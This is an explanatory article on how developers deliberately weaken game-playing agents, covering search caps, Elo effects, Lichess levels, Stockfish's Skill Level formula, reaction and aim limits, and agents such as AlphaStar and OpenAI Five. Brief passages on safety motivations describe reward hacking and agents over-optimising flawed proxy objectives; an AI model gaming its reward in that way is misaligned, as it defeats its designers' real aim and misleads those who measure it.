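# Techniques for deliberately limiting how strongly game-playing agents optimise their objectives

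## Why are game-playing agents made weaker than they could be?

A game-playing agent is a program that acts as a player, such as the computer opponent in a chess application or an enemy soldier in a shooter. Its objective is the quantity its developers built it to maximise, such as its chance of winning. In many games, the agent beats almost everyone at full strength, so developers deliberately weaken it. They may let it calculate less, have it pick worse moves, change its objective, tune it to its human opponent or train it to copy people who play badly. AI safety researchers have proposed similar limits to stop capable agents from pursuing flawed objectives too hard.

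### How an agent chooses a move

An agent rates how good a position or move is with a number, called its evaluation. Chess programs traditionally measure this in pawns, but the example below uses the agent's chance of winning, from 0 to 1. The agent has three moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each.

| Agent's move | Evaluation before any reply | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Worst case |
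|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take a pawn | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B: guard the king | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C: advance | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing, and its classic form is minimax. The agent assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the agent, so it values each move at the minimum over the replies and plays the move with the largest minimum. Here max(0.20, 0.50, 0.40) = 0.50, so it plays move B. Without looking ahead, it would have taken the pawn, and a competent opponent would have left it with one chance in five. A real chess program does the same over many more turns. It evaluates the positions where it stops looking and passes the values back up the tree, taking the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where the agent moves. The computation required grows quickly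 with depth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side make 35⁴, or roughly 1.5 million, sequences.

Go has hundreds of legal moves per turn, and programmers long struggled to write a good evaluation for an unfinished Go position. Monte Carlo tree search gets round both difficulties by sampling. In each of thousands of simulations the agent follows a path down the tree, adds a new position at the end of it, estimates the result from there (by playing random moves to the finish or, in newer programs, with a neural network) and updates the average result of every move on the path. A common rule for steering the path is to take the move with the largest value of

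average result + k × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of simulations from the position so far, n is the number that went through the move, and k is a constant. Suppose that after 100 simulations the agent has tried A 15 times with an average of 0.32, B 60 times with 0.52 and C 25 times with 0.43. With k = 1 the three totals are 0.87, 0.80 and 0.86. The next simulation goes to A, the worst-looking move, because the agent has the least information about it. At the opponent's turns the same rule favours replies that hurt the agent, so the average for A sinks towards 0.20 and B collects most of the trials. When time runs out, the agent plays the move it has tried most often.

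The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated R₁ can expect, against a player rated R₂, an average score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. At a gap of 1,600 points the weaker side can expect about one point in ten thousand games, and the gap between an ordinary club player and a top chess engine is wider than that.

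### Developers' reasons

Few people enjoy playing an opponent they have little chance of beating. *Cleverness isn't everything for a gaming artificial intelligence* (Heaven, 2016) reported that the European Go champion Fan Hui, who lost five straight games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, likened the experience to playing against a wall. Game Developer quoted the designer Dan Kline as telling a 2013 conference of game programmers that "everybody hates to lose to Deep Blue", the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In *Playing to Lose*, a 2008 talk on the strategy series *Civilization*, Soren Johnson distinguished "good" AI from "fun" AI and placed his own games awkwardly between the two.

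A developer can make an agent less accurate without changing the player's impression of it, as the programmer Mick West describes in *Intelligent Mistakes* (2009). In his first commercial game, a snooker simulation, the agent chose the most valuable ball it could pot, and on the easy level West added a random error to the angle of the shot. The client complained that the agent was too good, so West made the expert level less accurate. This didn't fix the problem, and the client eventually came to the office to explain it. The missed shots on the easy level were fine, but the agent's positional play was too good, because it kept leaving the white ball in a convenient spot for the next shot. The program contained no positional play. The agent could pot from anywhere, so every spot looked convenient, and the client thought the agent was choosing them deliberately.

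West concluded that the computer has to let the player win in a way that feels earned. The outcome should stay open, and someone who plays badly should still lose, ideally by a margin that invites another try. Steve Lopez (2005), in *Intelligent mistakes*, a column for the chess software company ChessBase, gave handicap levels much the same purpose, which was to offer players a chance of winning and spare them heavy defeats. He was less sympathetic to customers who wanted subtler errors. He printed a game in which Black gives away a knight and then castles into checkmate, the sort of blunder that users call inhuman, and revealed that Black was a human tournament player. Lopez suspected that users complained because they wanted to win without feeling that the program had let them, and that the quality of the errors had little to do with it.

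Agents are also weakened for teaching, so that they make mistakes a player can learn from. Lopez describes how the Sparring mode of ChessBase's program Fritz steers into positions where the player can win material by a combination, which strong players can ask to be several moves long. Lopez values a handicap level because the player must then convert the advantage into a win against stiff resistance. AI Factory's *Playing Badly Well* makes a similar argument for a popular phone app, whose chess program errs as a person might so that users can practise setting traps that would work on people. It credits this in part for the app's success, but the app's popularity alone cannot confirm that guess.

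In other games the agent plays a character, and winning matters little. In *What is Game AI?*, Kevin Dill (2013) contrasted the textbook intelligent agent, which acts to maximise its chances of success, with the cartoon coyote, who does the opposite and still holds the audience. For Dill, the agent exists to create an experience. The programmer Lars Lidén applied this view in eleven rules for "artificial stupidity", which Laird and Jamin report in *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a University of Michigan lecture. Enemies should miss with their first shot, warn the player before attacking from behind, and attack one or two at a time while the rest look busy. They should press hard until the player is nearly dead and then ease off. Dill used "artificial stupidity" for behaviour he wanted to eliminate, such as a soldier walking into walls or ignoring gunfire. Lidén also objected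 to accidental weaknesses, because they remind players that they are fighting a program, and wanted planned ones instead.

The remaining reason for weakening agents is to compare them fairly with humans. According to Laird and Jamin, an unrestricted agent has perfect information about its opponent, time for any calculation and flawless action. West notes that in a shooter, the agent has the player's position to within a billionth of an inch. When such an agent wins, researchers can't infer much about the quality of its decisions, because its perception and execution could account for the result. Researchers who want to compare an agent's judgement with a human's therefore restrict what the agent sees and how fast it acts.

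Some agents are already too weak. Johnson (2010), in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, complained of this in strategy games where the computer must play by the same rules as the human. In *Empire: Total War*, the agent could not coordinate ships and troops well enough to invade from the sea, and players who noticed stopped guarding their coasts. Learning agents have since reached top human level in some games of this type, including *StarCraft II*, but a studio that ships a hand-written agent may still find that it plays too weakly.

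### How studios build their agents

For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed seventeen people who create game agents: seven at large studios, four at independent studios and six at industrial research labs. The studio developers seldom mentioned anything like the search described above. They commonly used finite state machines, in which the agent switches between modes such as "patrol" and "attack" when set triggers occur, and behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in a branching order. Some used utility systems, which score the available actions with hand-tuned formulas, or planners, which look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The lab researchers used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) and imitation of recorded play.

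Game-playing agents often have little computing power even before developers limit it for the player's sake. One engineer had three milliseconds to produce actions for twenty-four opponents on seven-year-old hardware. The strength of such agents also depends largely on many numbers set by hand, and several developers called tuning them tedious and opaque.

Developers had particular trouble with difficulty levels. An engineer on strategy games complained that teams fail to plan for a range of levels. That engineer and another both found it harder to build an effective bot for a novice than for an experienced player. A third described the task as finding actions that are poor enough to beat but still interesting. A technique that suits an agent in one role may also not suit an agent in another. An enemy in a story campaign can fire slow projectiles that the player has time to dodge. A bot that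 stands in for a human player would seem less human if it did this, so developers add noise to its aim instead.

The people Jacob and colleagues interviewed judged their agents by win rates, kill-to-death ratios and resemblance to human play, but for one designer the most important question was "Is it fun?" The interviewees were few and recruited through personal referral, so the interviews show that these difficulties exist but not how common they are.

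### Five places for a limit

A developer can intervene at five points between the agent's abilities and its final move. In the small game tree above, the interventions might look like this.

| Where the limit sits | A version in the example |
|---|---|
| Computing and physical abilities | The agent stops before considering replies, and plays A |
| Rule for choosing among evaluated moves | The agent finds B, but plays C one time in four |
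| Objective | The agent accepts any move worth at least 0.40, so B or C |
| Response to the opponent | The agent plays B normally, and A after the opponent has lost three games running |
| Behaviour it is trained to copy | The agent plays A, because most beginners in its training games took the pawn |

West's angular error in snooker and the wide spread of enemy gunfire in *Half-Life*, which Laird and Jamin put at up to 40 degrees, both limit physical ability. West's later poker agents were limited in their choice of action. They ran the same calculations at every difficulty level, but the weak ones then departed from the best play, for instance by folding a hand worth playing.

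Changing the objective is a more fundamental step, because the agent may then play superbly towards something other than victory. According to West, Fritz's goal became to look as if it were trying to win while steering the human into a favourable position, which takes more calculation than ordinary play. Satisficing, which means accepting any option that reaches a set level, also changes the objective.

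An agent's strength can be limited in response to its opponent. Dill tells a story about the original *Warcraft*, which he confirmed with a programmer at its maker, Blizzard. The game sent waves of attackers until the player's defences had nearly collapsed, and then stopped. Players of any skill got a desperate battle and a narrow victory, as long as they never found out that the game was holding back. Agents can also copy people. Laird and Jamin suggest recording different people's driving to give a racing game opponents of different skill.

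All five differ from a handicap that leaves the agent at full strength. In the nineteenth century, chess masters gave weaker opponents odds by starting without a piece, such as a knight, and then played as well as they could. An agent at knight odds evaluates its positions as worse, but it still searches to full depth and plays the best move it finds. The agent also stays at full strength when the rules favour the human, as in *System Shock*, where the player's last bullet did double damage, according to a developer quoted by Kotaku Australia.

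Odds have drawbacks too. Lopez doubted that one adult in a hundred would accept them from a computer, and a strong player writing in ChessBase's *Playing with Fritz 18 at GM level* found that games at huge odds are too unlike real ones to teach much. Programmers responded by disguising the odds. The agent plays weakly for a few moves, losing a set amount of material apparently by accident, and then plays at full strength with fewer pieces.

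### Too good at the right objective

Developers who weaken a game-playing agent usually have no objection to its objective. A chess program should aim for checkmate, but it may succeed too often for its human opponent. Safety researchers want limits because the objective itself may be wrong. They worry that when an agent strongly optimises a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, it can score well on the proxy without achieving their real aim.

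Game developers also encounter "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a way to collect reward without doing the task. Jacob and colleagues interviewed a designer who had learned to distrust unusually high training scores because they came from reward hacking. Making such an agent slightly worse at collecting reward would not correct the faulty reward, and the direct fix is to design a better one.

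Dill's argument suggests that the line may be less sharp. If the purpose of a game agent is the player's experience, then winning was always a stand-in for it, chosen because nobody can write a formula for "fun". This objection has some merit, but the two situations still differ in what the developers know. A studio can watch a tester lose, see that the agent is too strong and weaken it until the game feels right. A designer who has not noticed the flaw in an objective has no such feedback to guide adjustments, and a weakened agent may still move towards the wrong result, but more slowly.

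## What happens when an agent gets less computing, slower reactions or poorer aim?

The simplest way to weaken an agent is to limit its resources or abilities. In a board game that means less search, and in an action game it usually means slower reactions, worse aim or a narrower view.

### Ways to cap a search

A developer can cap the search's depth in plies (moves by one side), the number of positions (nodes) it examines or its running time. In Monte Carlo tree search, the equivalent of a node cap is a cap on simulations.

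A time cap is easy to write, but it makes the same difficulty level stronger on a faster phone. Node and simulation caps avoid this, which is why *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measures a program's effort in searches per move instead of seconds. A depth cap doesn't depend on the hardware either, but the work it allows varies with the position. Chess engines search to depth 1, then start again to depth 2, and so on, so a node cap may cut the engine off halfway through a pass. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, a forum post mainly about a match discussed below, Alayan (2020) guessed, without a proper measurement, that this makes a chess engine about 100 Elo weaker than if it managed the same total time itself.

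### How much strength a halving removes

The table compares two chess programs. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, uses a heavily refined form of minimax. Braun's program uses Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does. Braun rated it in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed node counts, and took Stockfish's ratings at those node counts from a curve that Meloni (2021) published in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*. A tenfold cut is 3.3 halvings, so the last column divides the loss by 3.3 to give the loss per halving.

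| Program | Cut in computing per move | Elo lost | Elo lost per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13 | 200,000 to 100,000 nodes | 130 | 130 |
| Stockfish 13 | 100,000 to 50,000 nodes | 140 | 140 |
| Stockfish 13 | 20,000 to 10,000 nodes | 230 | 230 |
| Stockfish 13 | 10,000 to 5,000 nodes | 250 | 250 |
| Stockfish 13 | 2,000 to 1,000 nodes | 190 | 190 |
| Braun's program | 100,000 to 10,000 searches | 137 | 41 |
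| Braun's program | 10,000 to 1,000 searches | 189 | 57 |
| Braun's program | 1,000 to 100 searches | 469 | 141 |
| Braun's program | 100 searches to none | 798 | – |

An agent that loses 41 Elo drops from an even score to about 44 points in 100 games, and one that loses 250 drops to about 19. The first few halvings of the search budget therefore weaken the agent only slightly, and a developer who wants a noticeably weaker opponent has to cut the budget much further. Braun's figures for the largest budgets may understate the effect of search, because the program also ran more simulations in parallel at those budgets, which can make each simulation less useful.

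Other tests of chess engines show the same general pattern. Alayan had Stockfish 11 play 1,000 games at 120,000 nodes per move against itself at 360,000. The weaker side won 37 and lost 643, a deficit of 244 Elo, or about 154 for each halving of nodes. In *Doubling of time control*, a tester gave Komodo 9.3 twice as much time as an identical copy and repeated the match at longer and longer time limits. The advantage shrank from 144 Elo to 51. John Kominek, replying to De Billoëz (2026) in *Real engine ELO*, reported that Stockfish 11 gained only 45 Elo when its node count was doubled from 268 million. Three quarters of those games were draws. Extra computing helps less when both sides play well enough to draw, because there are few mistakes to exploit.

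How much strength an agent loses also depends on the game. In crazyhouse, a chess variant where players put captured pieces back on the board, *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) found that a program with 1,600 simulations beat the same program with 800 by 80 games to 20 with no draws, a gap of about 241 Elo. For the Go program KataGo, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated gains over play without search of 325 Elo at 8 simulations per move and 1,762 at 512, or about 240 per doubling. In Connect 4, a much simpler game, *AlphaViT* (2024) found that a tree search program improved by only about 30 Elo between 1,600 and 6,400 simulations, so players would hardly notice if a developer cut its computing by three quarters.

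These ratings mostly come from programs playing each other. Kai Laskos, another poster in Alayan's thread, argued that near top human level, a change can produce a rating gap almost twice as large between programs as it would against people. Meloni tried to tie the scale to human ratings through an older engine, Fruit, whose rating came from a list calibrated on games between computers and people. On that indirect evidence, Stockfish needs fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat a top human player and fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club player. A modern processor core searches roughly a million nodes per second, so the engine would have to stop after about a thousandth of a second per move to give a good club player a chance.

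### Lichess's eight levels

Lichess, a free chess site, offers eight levels of computer opponent based on Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish. The settings below come from the source code of fishnet, the program that runs the chess engine for the site. The ratings are rough estimates from the forum thread *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, whose poster admitted the lowest three might be made up.

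| Level | Time cap (seconds) | Depth cap (plies) | Skill Level | Rough rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 | −9 | under 400 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 5 | −5 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 5 | −1 | 800 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 3 | 1100 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 5 | 7 | 1500 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 8 | 11 | 1900 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 13 | 16 | 2300 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 22 | 20 | 2800 or more |

The search stops at whichever cap it reaches first. Fairy-Stockfish's author, Fabian Fichter, confirmed this for level 8 in *What is "Stockfish Level 8" on Lichess?* (2021). From the starting position, Stockfish 14 completes depth 5 after about 740 nodes and depth 22 after about four million. At a million nodes per second, the first search takes under a thousandth of a second and the second about four seconds. The time cap therefore probably ends most searches at level 8 but should make almost no difference at the lowest levels, even though the engine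 does extra work there to rank four candidate moves.

The five lowest levels also share one depth cap, so neither cap explains why level 1 is so much weaker than level 5. Most of the difference must come from Skill Level, a setting that makes the engine choose worse moves on purpose. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Blass noted that level 2 had missed a checkmate in one move against a beginner, which a search five plies deep can't overlook. Older versions of the site's settings relied on depth to weaken play, capping the first five levels at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 plies. Lichess moved to the present scheme with an engine whose Skill Level could go below zero.

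### Why shallow search errs strangely

A search with a depth cap examines nearly every sequence of moves up to the cap and nothing beyond it. Programmers call the resulting mistakes the horizon effect, a name the chess programmer Hans Berliner introduced in 1973.

Suppose an agent's bishop has no safe square and the opponent threatens to take it. The agent counts material in pawns, with a bishop worth 3 and a queen worth 9. It can make a quiet move elsewhere or attack the opponent's queen with a pawn that the queen can safely capture. The agent searches three plies (its own move, the opponent's reply and its next move).

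- After the quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop and the agent can win nothing back. The value is −3.
- After the pawn push, the opponent can take the bishop, but then the agent takes the queen and comes out 6 ahead. The opponent does better to take the pawn with the queen, which leaves the agent 1 behind. The value is −1.

The agent pushes the pawn, and the queen captures it. The bishop is still trapped, so the opponent takes it next, and the agent has lost 4 pawns' worth of material instead of 3. In the three-ply search, the sacrifice seemed to save the bishop because it delayed the bishop's capture until after the cut-off. With a five-ply search, the agent would have given the pawn push its true value of −4 and avoided it.

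Most chess engines would avoid this error. They add a quiescence search, which continues past the depth cap through captures and similar forcing moves until the position settles, and it would find the capture of the bishop. Quiescence search doesn't help much with slow threats. If it is the agent's turn and the opponent has a pawn that needs five undisturbed moves to become a queen, the promotion is ten plies away, with no capture on the way to extend the search. A five-ply agent can ignore the pawn for several moves and start trying to stop it only when it is too late. Its evaluation may include a bonus for advanced pawns because they are generally dangerous, but the agent can't calculate that this one will promote.

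Human beginners tend to make the opposite mistakes from an agent with a short search. They can understand that a pawn is running for promotion and still leave a piece where the opponent can take it, which the agent almost never does. A single rating would not show how uneven the agent's play is. In *Stockfish Level Settings on LiChess* (2022), the player Odd Gunnar Malin estimated that a two-move search could beat an 1800-rated player in a complicated position but played endgames worse than someone rated 1000.

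Some players prefer these errors to the alternatives. A reader of Meloni's article, who gave his own rating as about 1500, watched Stockfish 15 play at depth 4 and estimated its rating at 1700 to 1900. He thought it played like an experienced player who sometimes missed complicated tactics, and he disliked engines weakened by random errors in their evaluation. Meloni, however, found it hard to get human-looking play by weakening a very strong engine, and preferred to play against old or naturally weak ones. Each view is one person's impression, but the reader's estimate suggests why a depth cap alone can't produce an opponent for beginners, since he rated even a four-ply search above himself.

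### Strong play with no search

Neural networks make the problem worse. In AlphaZero-style programs, the network gives each move a prior probability P before any search, and the search repeatedly follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, N and n again count the simulations from the position and through the move, and c is a constant. While n is small the prior dominates, and with more simulations Q takes over. Cutting the simulations therefore pushes the agent back towards the network's first choice. (*AlphaDDA* (2021) varies the number of simulations during play to match an opponent.) With no simulations at all, the agent plays whatever the network rates highest, and that can be very good.

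Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, set out to test how good. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, and trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the 15 billion resulting values. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move and plays the best one. It never examines a sequence of replies. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. In a tournament against other programs, on a separate scale, it rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also removed the search from two existing programs:

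| Program | With 400 simulations | Network's preferred move only |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2470 | 1777 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2858 | 2292 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Removing its search lowered its rating by 566 Elo, but it was still far stronger than most players. Someone rated 1500 on the same scale could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against the version without search.

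Networks have improved since then. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a new network on Leela's self-play games and measured it on Ruoss and colleagues' scale. The network scored 2374 when it played its top-ranked move and 2466 when it compared the positions after each legal move. *CHSM8* (2026) tested Ruoss and colleagues' own networks against Stockfish and rated them between 2403 and 2584. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a Leela network without search beat a human rated above 2100 by 5–0.

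"Grandmaster-level" is probably too generous a label. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because the evidence against humans comes from fast online games and that one five-game match. Online ratings run higher than ratings from in-person tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks at slow tournament time limits, which give a human longer to find the flaws. Search also still matters at the top, where *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with their full search, though on another scale. A network at either master or grandmaster level would still beat a club player.

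This happens because much of the searching takes place before the game, when the training data is produced. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from about 8,900 days of Stockfish calculation, and Monroe and colleagues' learned from games in which Leela examined 600 nodes per move. Limiting computing during the game doesn't remove what a network has learned. How weak an agent becomes without search depends on its network. Braun's network has 6.3 million parameters and trained for two and a half days, and without search the agent's rating fell to 1658.

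### Reactions, aim and sight

In action games, developers more often limit the agent's body than its calculations. An aiming error is the easiest case to put in numbers. Suppose each shot misses the intended direction by a random angle from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The shot hits a target of half-width w at distance d if the error is smaller than arctan(w/d), so the chance of a hit is

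2Φ(arctan(w/d) / σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3° and a target half a metre wide, the agent hits 66% of the time at 5 metres, 37% at 10 metres and 19% at 20 metres. The same setting thus gives the player something to do about it, which is to keep away.

A reaction delay makes the agent act on old information. If the player runs sideways at 5 metres per second and the agent uses a position that is 0.25 seconds old, it aims 1.25 metres behind the player. However, an agent that assumes the player will keep running can aim ahead and cancel the error. The delay then matters only when the player changes direction, so a developer who wants it to matter more also has to limit the agent's prediction.

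With limited sight, the program gives the agent the player's current position only if the player is inside the agent's field of view and a straight line traced between them hits no wall. Otherwise, the agent gets only the player's last known position, and the player can slip round behind the agent.

Developers can also limit a group without making any individual enemy worse at fighting, as in Lidén's rule about attacking one or two at a time. Under a common scheme, an enemy needs a permit to attack, and the game issues only a few permits at once. Six enemies that each do 10 points of damage per second would do 60 together, but with two permits they do 20.

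### OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Gran Turismo Sophy

Research agents that played against professionals were limited in these ways to make the matches fairer. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the battle game *Dota 2*, originally reacted in 80 milliseconds. OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds before a public match in August 2018. It reported no visible change in how the agents played and attributed this to their strength in teamwork. The version that beat the world champions in April 2019 received every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames per second. With processing delays, it responded to new events after 167 to 267 milliseconds, close to the typical human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds.

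Critics answered that reaction time was only part of OpenAI Five's advantage. The agent also received positions and health directly from the game as numbers, while its human opponents had to find them on a crowded screen.

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, had beaten two professionals. It pointed out that AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute than they did and responded after 350 milliseconds on average. Players replied that human counts include many redundant clicks, and that AlphaStar had produced bursts of fast, exact commands in battle that no human could match. It had also observed the whole visible map at once without moving a camera. For the version it published that October, DeepMind added a camera view and a cap of 22 non-repeated actions in any five seconds. This version still ranked above 99.8% of active players.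 The critics were right about the matches against the two professionals, because averages can hide what happens in the few seconds that decide a battle. But the October results show that AlphaStar did not need those bursts to beat nearly all active players.

Sony AI ran a more direct test on Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent it described in 2022 that later appeared in *Gran Turismo 7*. Sophy normally responds in under 30 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for a professional athlete. The researchers retrained it with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still lapped the test track faster than the best human. An agent that trains under a limit can learn to work around it, for example by braking earlier. Adding the same delay after training would probably hurt the agent more.

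All these limits restrict what an agent can do, but not how hard it pursues its objective. A chess engine limited to five plies still plays the best move it can find at that depth, and a soldier with poor aim still shoots to kill. If the agent's remaining abilities are enough to win, as they were for Sophy and for chess networks without search, the human player still loses.

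## How does an agent choose a worse move on purpose?

A developer can let an agent search normally and then have it play a move that it rated lower. The agent can then make elementary mistakes that even a shallow search avoids, so this technique suits opponents for beginners. The hard part is controlling how bad the mistakes are. According to *Playing Strength*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, observed that a player's practical strength depends mainly on the quality of their worst moves. If Romstad is right, an agent that plays nineteen good moves and then gives away a piece is much weaker than its average move suggests.

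### Stockfish's Skill Level

Stockfish's Skill Level setting runs from 0 to 20. At 20 the engine plays normally. At any lower level, the source code of Stockfish (2022) has it do the following:

1. The engine searches for the four best moves instead of only the best one, and gives each of these candidates a score.
2. When it finishes the pass at depth 1 + level, it picks one candidate with a partly random formula.
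3. It carries on searching until it reaches its time limit or another cap, and then plays the move it picked earlier. If it stops before reaching depth 1 + level, it picks at the end, from the latest scores.

At level 0, Stockfish picks its move after looking one ply ahead, plus a quiescence search through captures. At level 10, it picks after eleven plies. A low level makes the scores less reliable and the choice more random, and extra thinking time hardly helps because the engine has already chosen. Searching for four moves also weakens play somewhat. In the Stockfish FAQ, the developers advise users who want the strongest move to search for only one, since searching for the others uses computation.

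To pick a move, the engine adds a bonus to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. The code calls the bonus "push":

push = (weakness × gap + delta × random) / 128

- Weakness is 120 − 2 × level.
- Gap is the distance between the candidate's score and the best score.
- Delta is the distance between the best and worst candidates' scores, up to a maximum of one pawn.
- Random is a whole number from 0 to weakness − 1, which the engine draws afresh for each candidate.

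The first part of the bonus closes most of the gap between a bad move's score and the best score. Suppose the four candidates score 50, 40, 10 and −50, in hundredths of a pawn, so that delta is 100. At level 0, weakness is 120. The worst move has a gap of 100 and receives 120 × 100 / 128 = 93.75, which leaves it about 6 points behind the best. The second part then adds a random 0 to 93 points to each move, so the choice is nearly even. At level 19, weakness is 82, so about 36% of each gap remains, and the random part adds at most 63 points.

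| Candidate's score | Score with fixed bonus, level 0 | Chance of playing it | Score with fixed bonus, level 19 | Chance of playing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 28% | 50.0 | 45% |
| 40 | 49.4 | 27% | 46.4 | 36% |
| 10 | 47.5 | 25% | 35.6 | 17% |
| −50 | 43.8 | 20% | 14.1 | 2% |

The chances are calculated as if the random number were continuous. Even one step below full strength, the engine plays its first choice less than half the time in this position. It is still a strong opponent, because most of its alternatives are only slightly worse and it can search up to twenty plies before choosing a move.

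### When the engine gives away its queen

A queen is traditionally worth nine pawns, or 900 points. At level 0, a 900-point gap in score shrinks to 56, which is less than the 93 points the random part can add. The engine can therefore play a move that its search has scored as losing the queen.

How often the engine loses its queen this way depends on the other candidate moves. If three of the four candidates keep the queen and are equally good, the engine picks the losing one about 0.6% of the time. If only one keeps the queen, the engine loses it about 18% of the time. A level 0 engine will seldom move its queen to a square where the opponent can take it, because most positions offer four better moves. It is much more likely to leave an attacked queen where it is.

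The formula also limits the error. A worse move can be chosen only if the remaining gap is no larger than the random part's maximum. When delta is at its cap of one pawn, the original gap can't exceed (weakness − 1) / (128 − weakness) pawns.

| Skill Level | Weakness | Share of each gap that remains | Largest error the engine can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 6% | 14.9 pawns |
| 5 | 110 | 14% | 6.1 pawns |
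| 10 | 100 | 22% | 3.5 pawns |
| 15 | 90 | 30% | 2.3 pawns |
| 19 | 82 | 36% | 1.8 pawns |

When an engine chooses a worse move on purpose, the move is worse according to the engine's own scores at the time. A move that seems to lose one pawn after a one-ply search may turn out to lose a rook.

Engines score a forced checkmate as an enormous advantage, about 32,000 points in Stockfish's case. At level 0, about 6% of that advantage remains, far more than the random part can make up, so the engine always plays a mate in one unless another candidate also forces mate. But Lichess's three lowest levels use negative Skill Levels. If Fairy-Stockfish applies the same formula to them, weakness rises above 128 at any level below −4, and the formula adds more to a bad move's score than the gap between that move and the best one. At −5, the setting for Lichess's level 2, a worse move would score higher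 than the best one by 1.6% of the gap, even before the random part is added. This hardly matters in ordinary positions. But when one candidate gives mate and another doesn't, 1.6% of the gap is nearly 500 points, so the engine would never play the mate. This could explain the missed mate that Blass reported and attributed to a random move.

In January 2015 Stockfish developer Marco Costalba simplified the formula to weaken the engine's play, after users of a phone app complained that even level 0 beat beginners. According to the change notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135* (2015), this lowered its strength by about 170 Elo at level 0, 130 at level 1 and 8 at level 10.

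The formula was still in use in July 2026, when Miloslav Macůrek fixed a crash that affected only the weakened engine. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026), the code relied on the first move in its list having the highest score. In endgames that the engine looks up in a database of solved positions, it sorts the list by the database's results instead. Delta could then turn negative, and the engine would reject every candidate and crash or send an illegal move.

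A higher setting doesn't always do better against a given opponent. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, tested Stockfish 15.1 with 10 milliseconds per move, using an option that converts a target Elo rating into a Skill Level. The 2000 setting won all 200 games against the lowest setting. The 2500 setting took 93.8% of the points against the 2000 setting, but only 93.9% over 400 games against the lowest setting. It lost 18 of those 400 games, all by checkmate and after an average of 155 plies. Flick and colleagues could not identify the cause, but suggested that random move choice may matter more in long games. The formula gives some reason to doubt this. The 2000 and 2500 settings correspond to Skill Levels of about 6.6 and 13.3, at which the largest possible errors are 5.0 and 2.7 pawns, so random choice alone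 should have made the 2500 setting safer.

### Softmax choice over visit counts

Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search have another measure of a move's quality, which is the number of simulations that went through it, or its visit count. In a softmax choice the agent picks at random but favours the better-rated options. With visit counts N₁, N₂ and so on, the chance of playing move i is

P(i) = Nᵢᶻ / (N₁ᶻ + N₂ᶻ + …),

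where z is the strength index. A very large z means that the agent always plays the most-visited move. At z = 1 it plays each move in proportion to its visits, at z = 0 it treats all moves alike, and when z is negative it prefers the moves it visited least. AlphaZero used two of these settings, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its 2017 paper, describes. It chose moves in proportion to their visits while it was training and always took the most-visited move when its developers measured its strength.

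Suppose that after 1,000 simulations four moves have 600, 300, 90 and 10 visits. At z = −1 their weights are 1/600, 1/300, 1/90 and 1/10, which add up to 0.116, so the agent picks the last move with probability 0.1 / 0.116, or 86%. The three right-hand columns show what happens if the agent first drops every move with fewer than 60 visits, a tenth of the top move's total.

| Visits | z = 1 | z = 0 | z = −1 | z = 1, after the cut | z = 0, after the cut | z = −1, after the cut |
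|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 25% | 1% | 61% | 33% | 10% |
| 300 | 30% | 25% | 3% | 30% | 33% | 21% |
| 90 | 9% | 25% | 10% | 9% | 33% | 69% |
| 10 | 1% | 25% | 86% | – | – | – |

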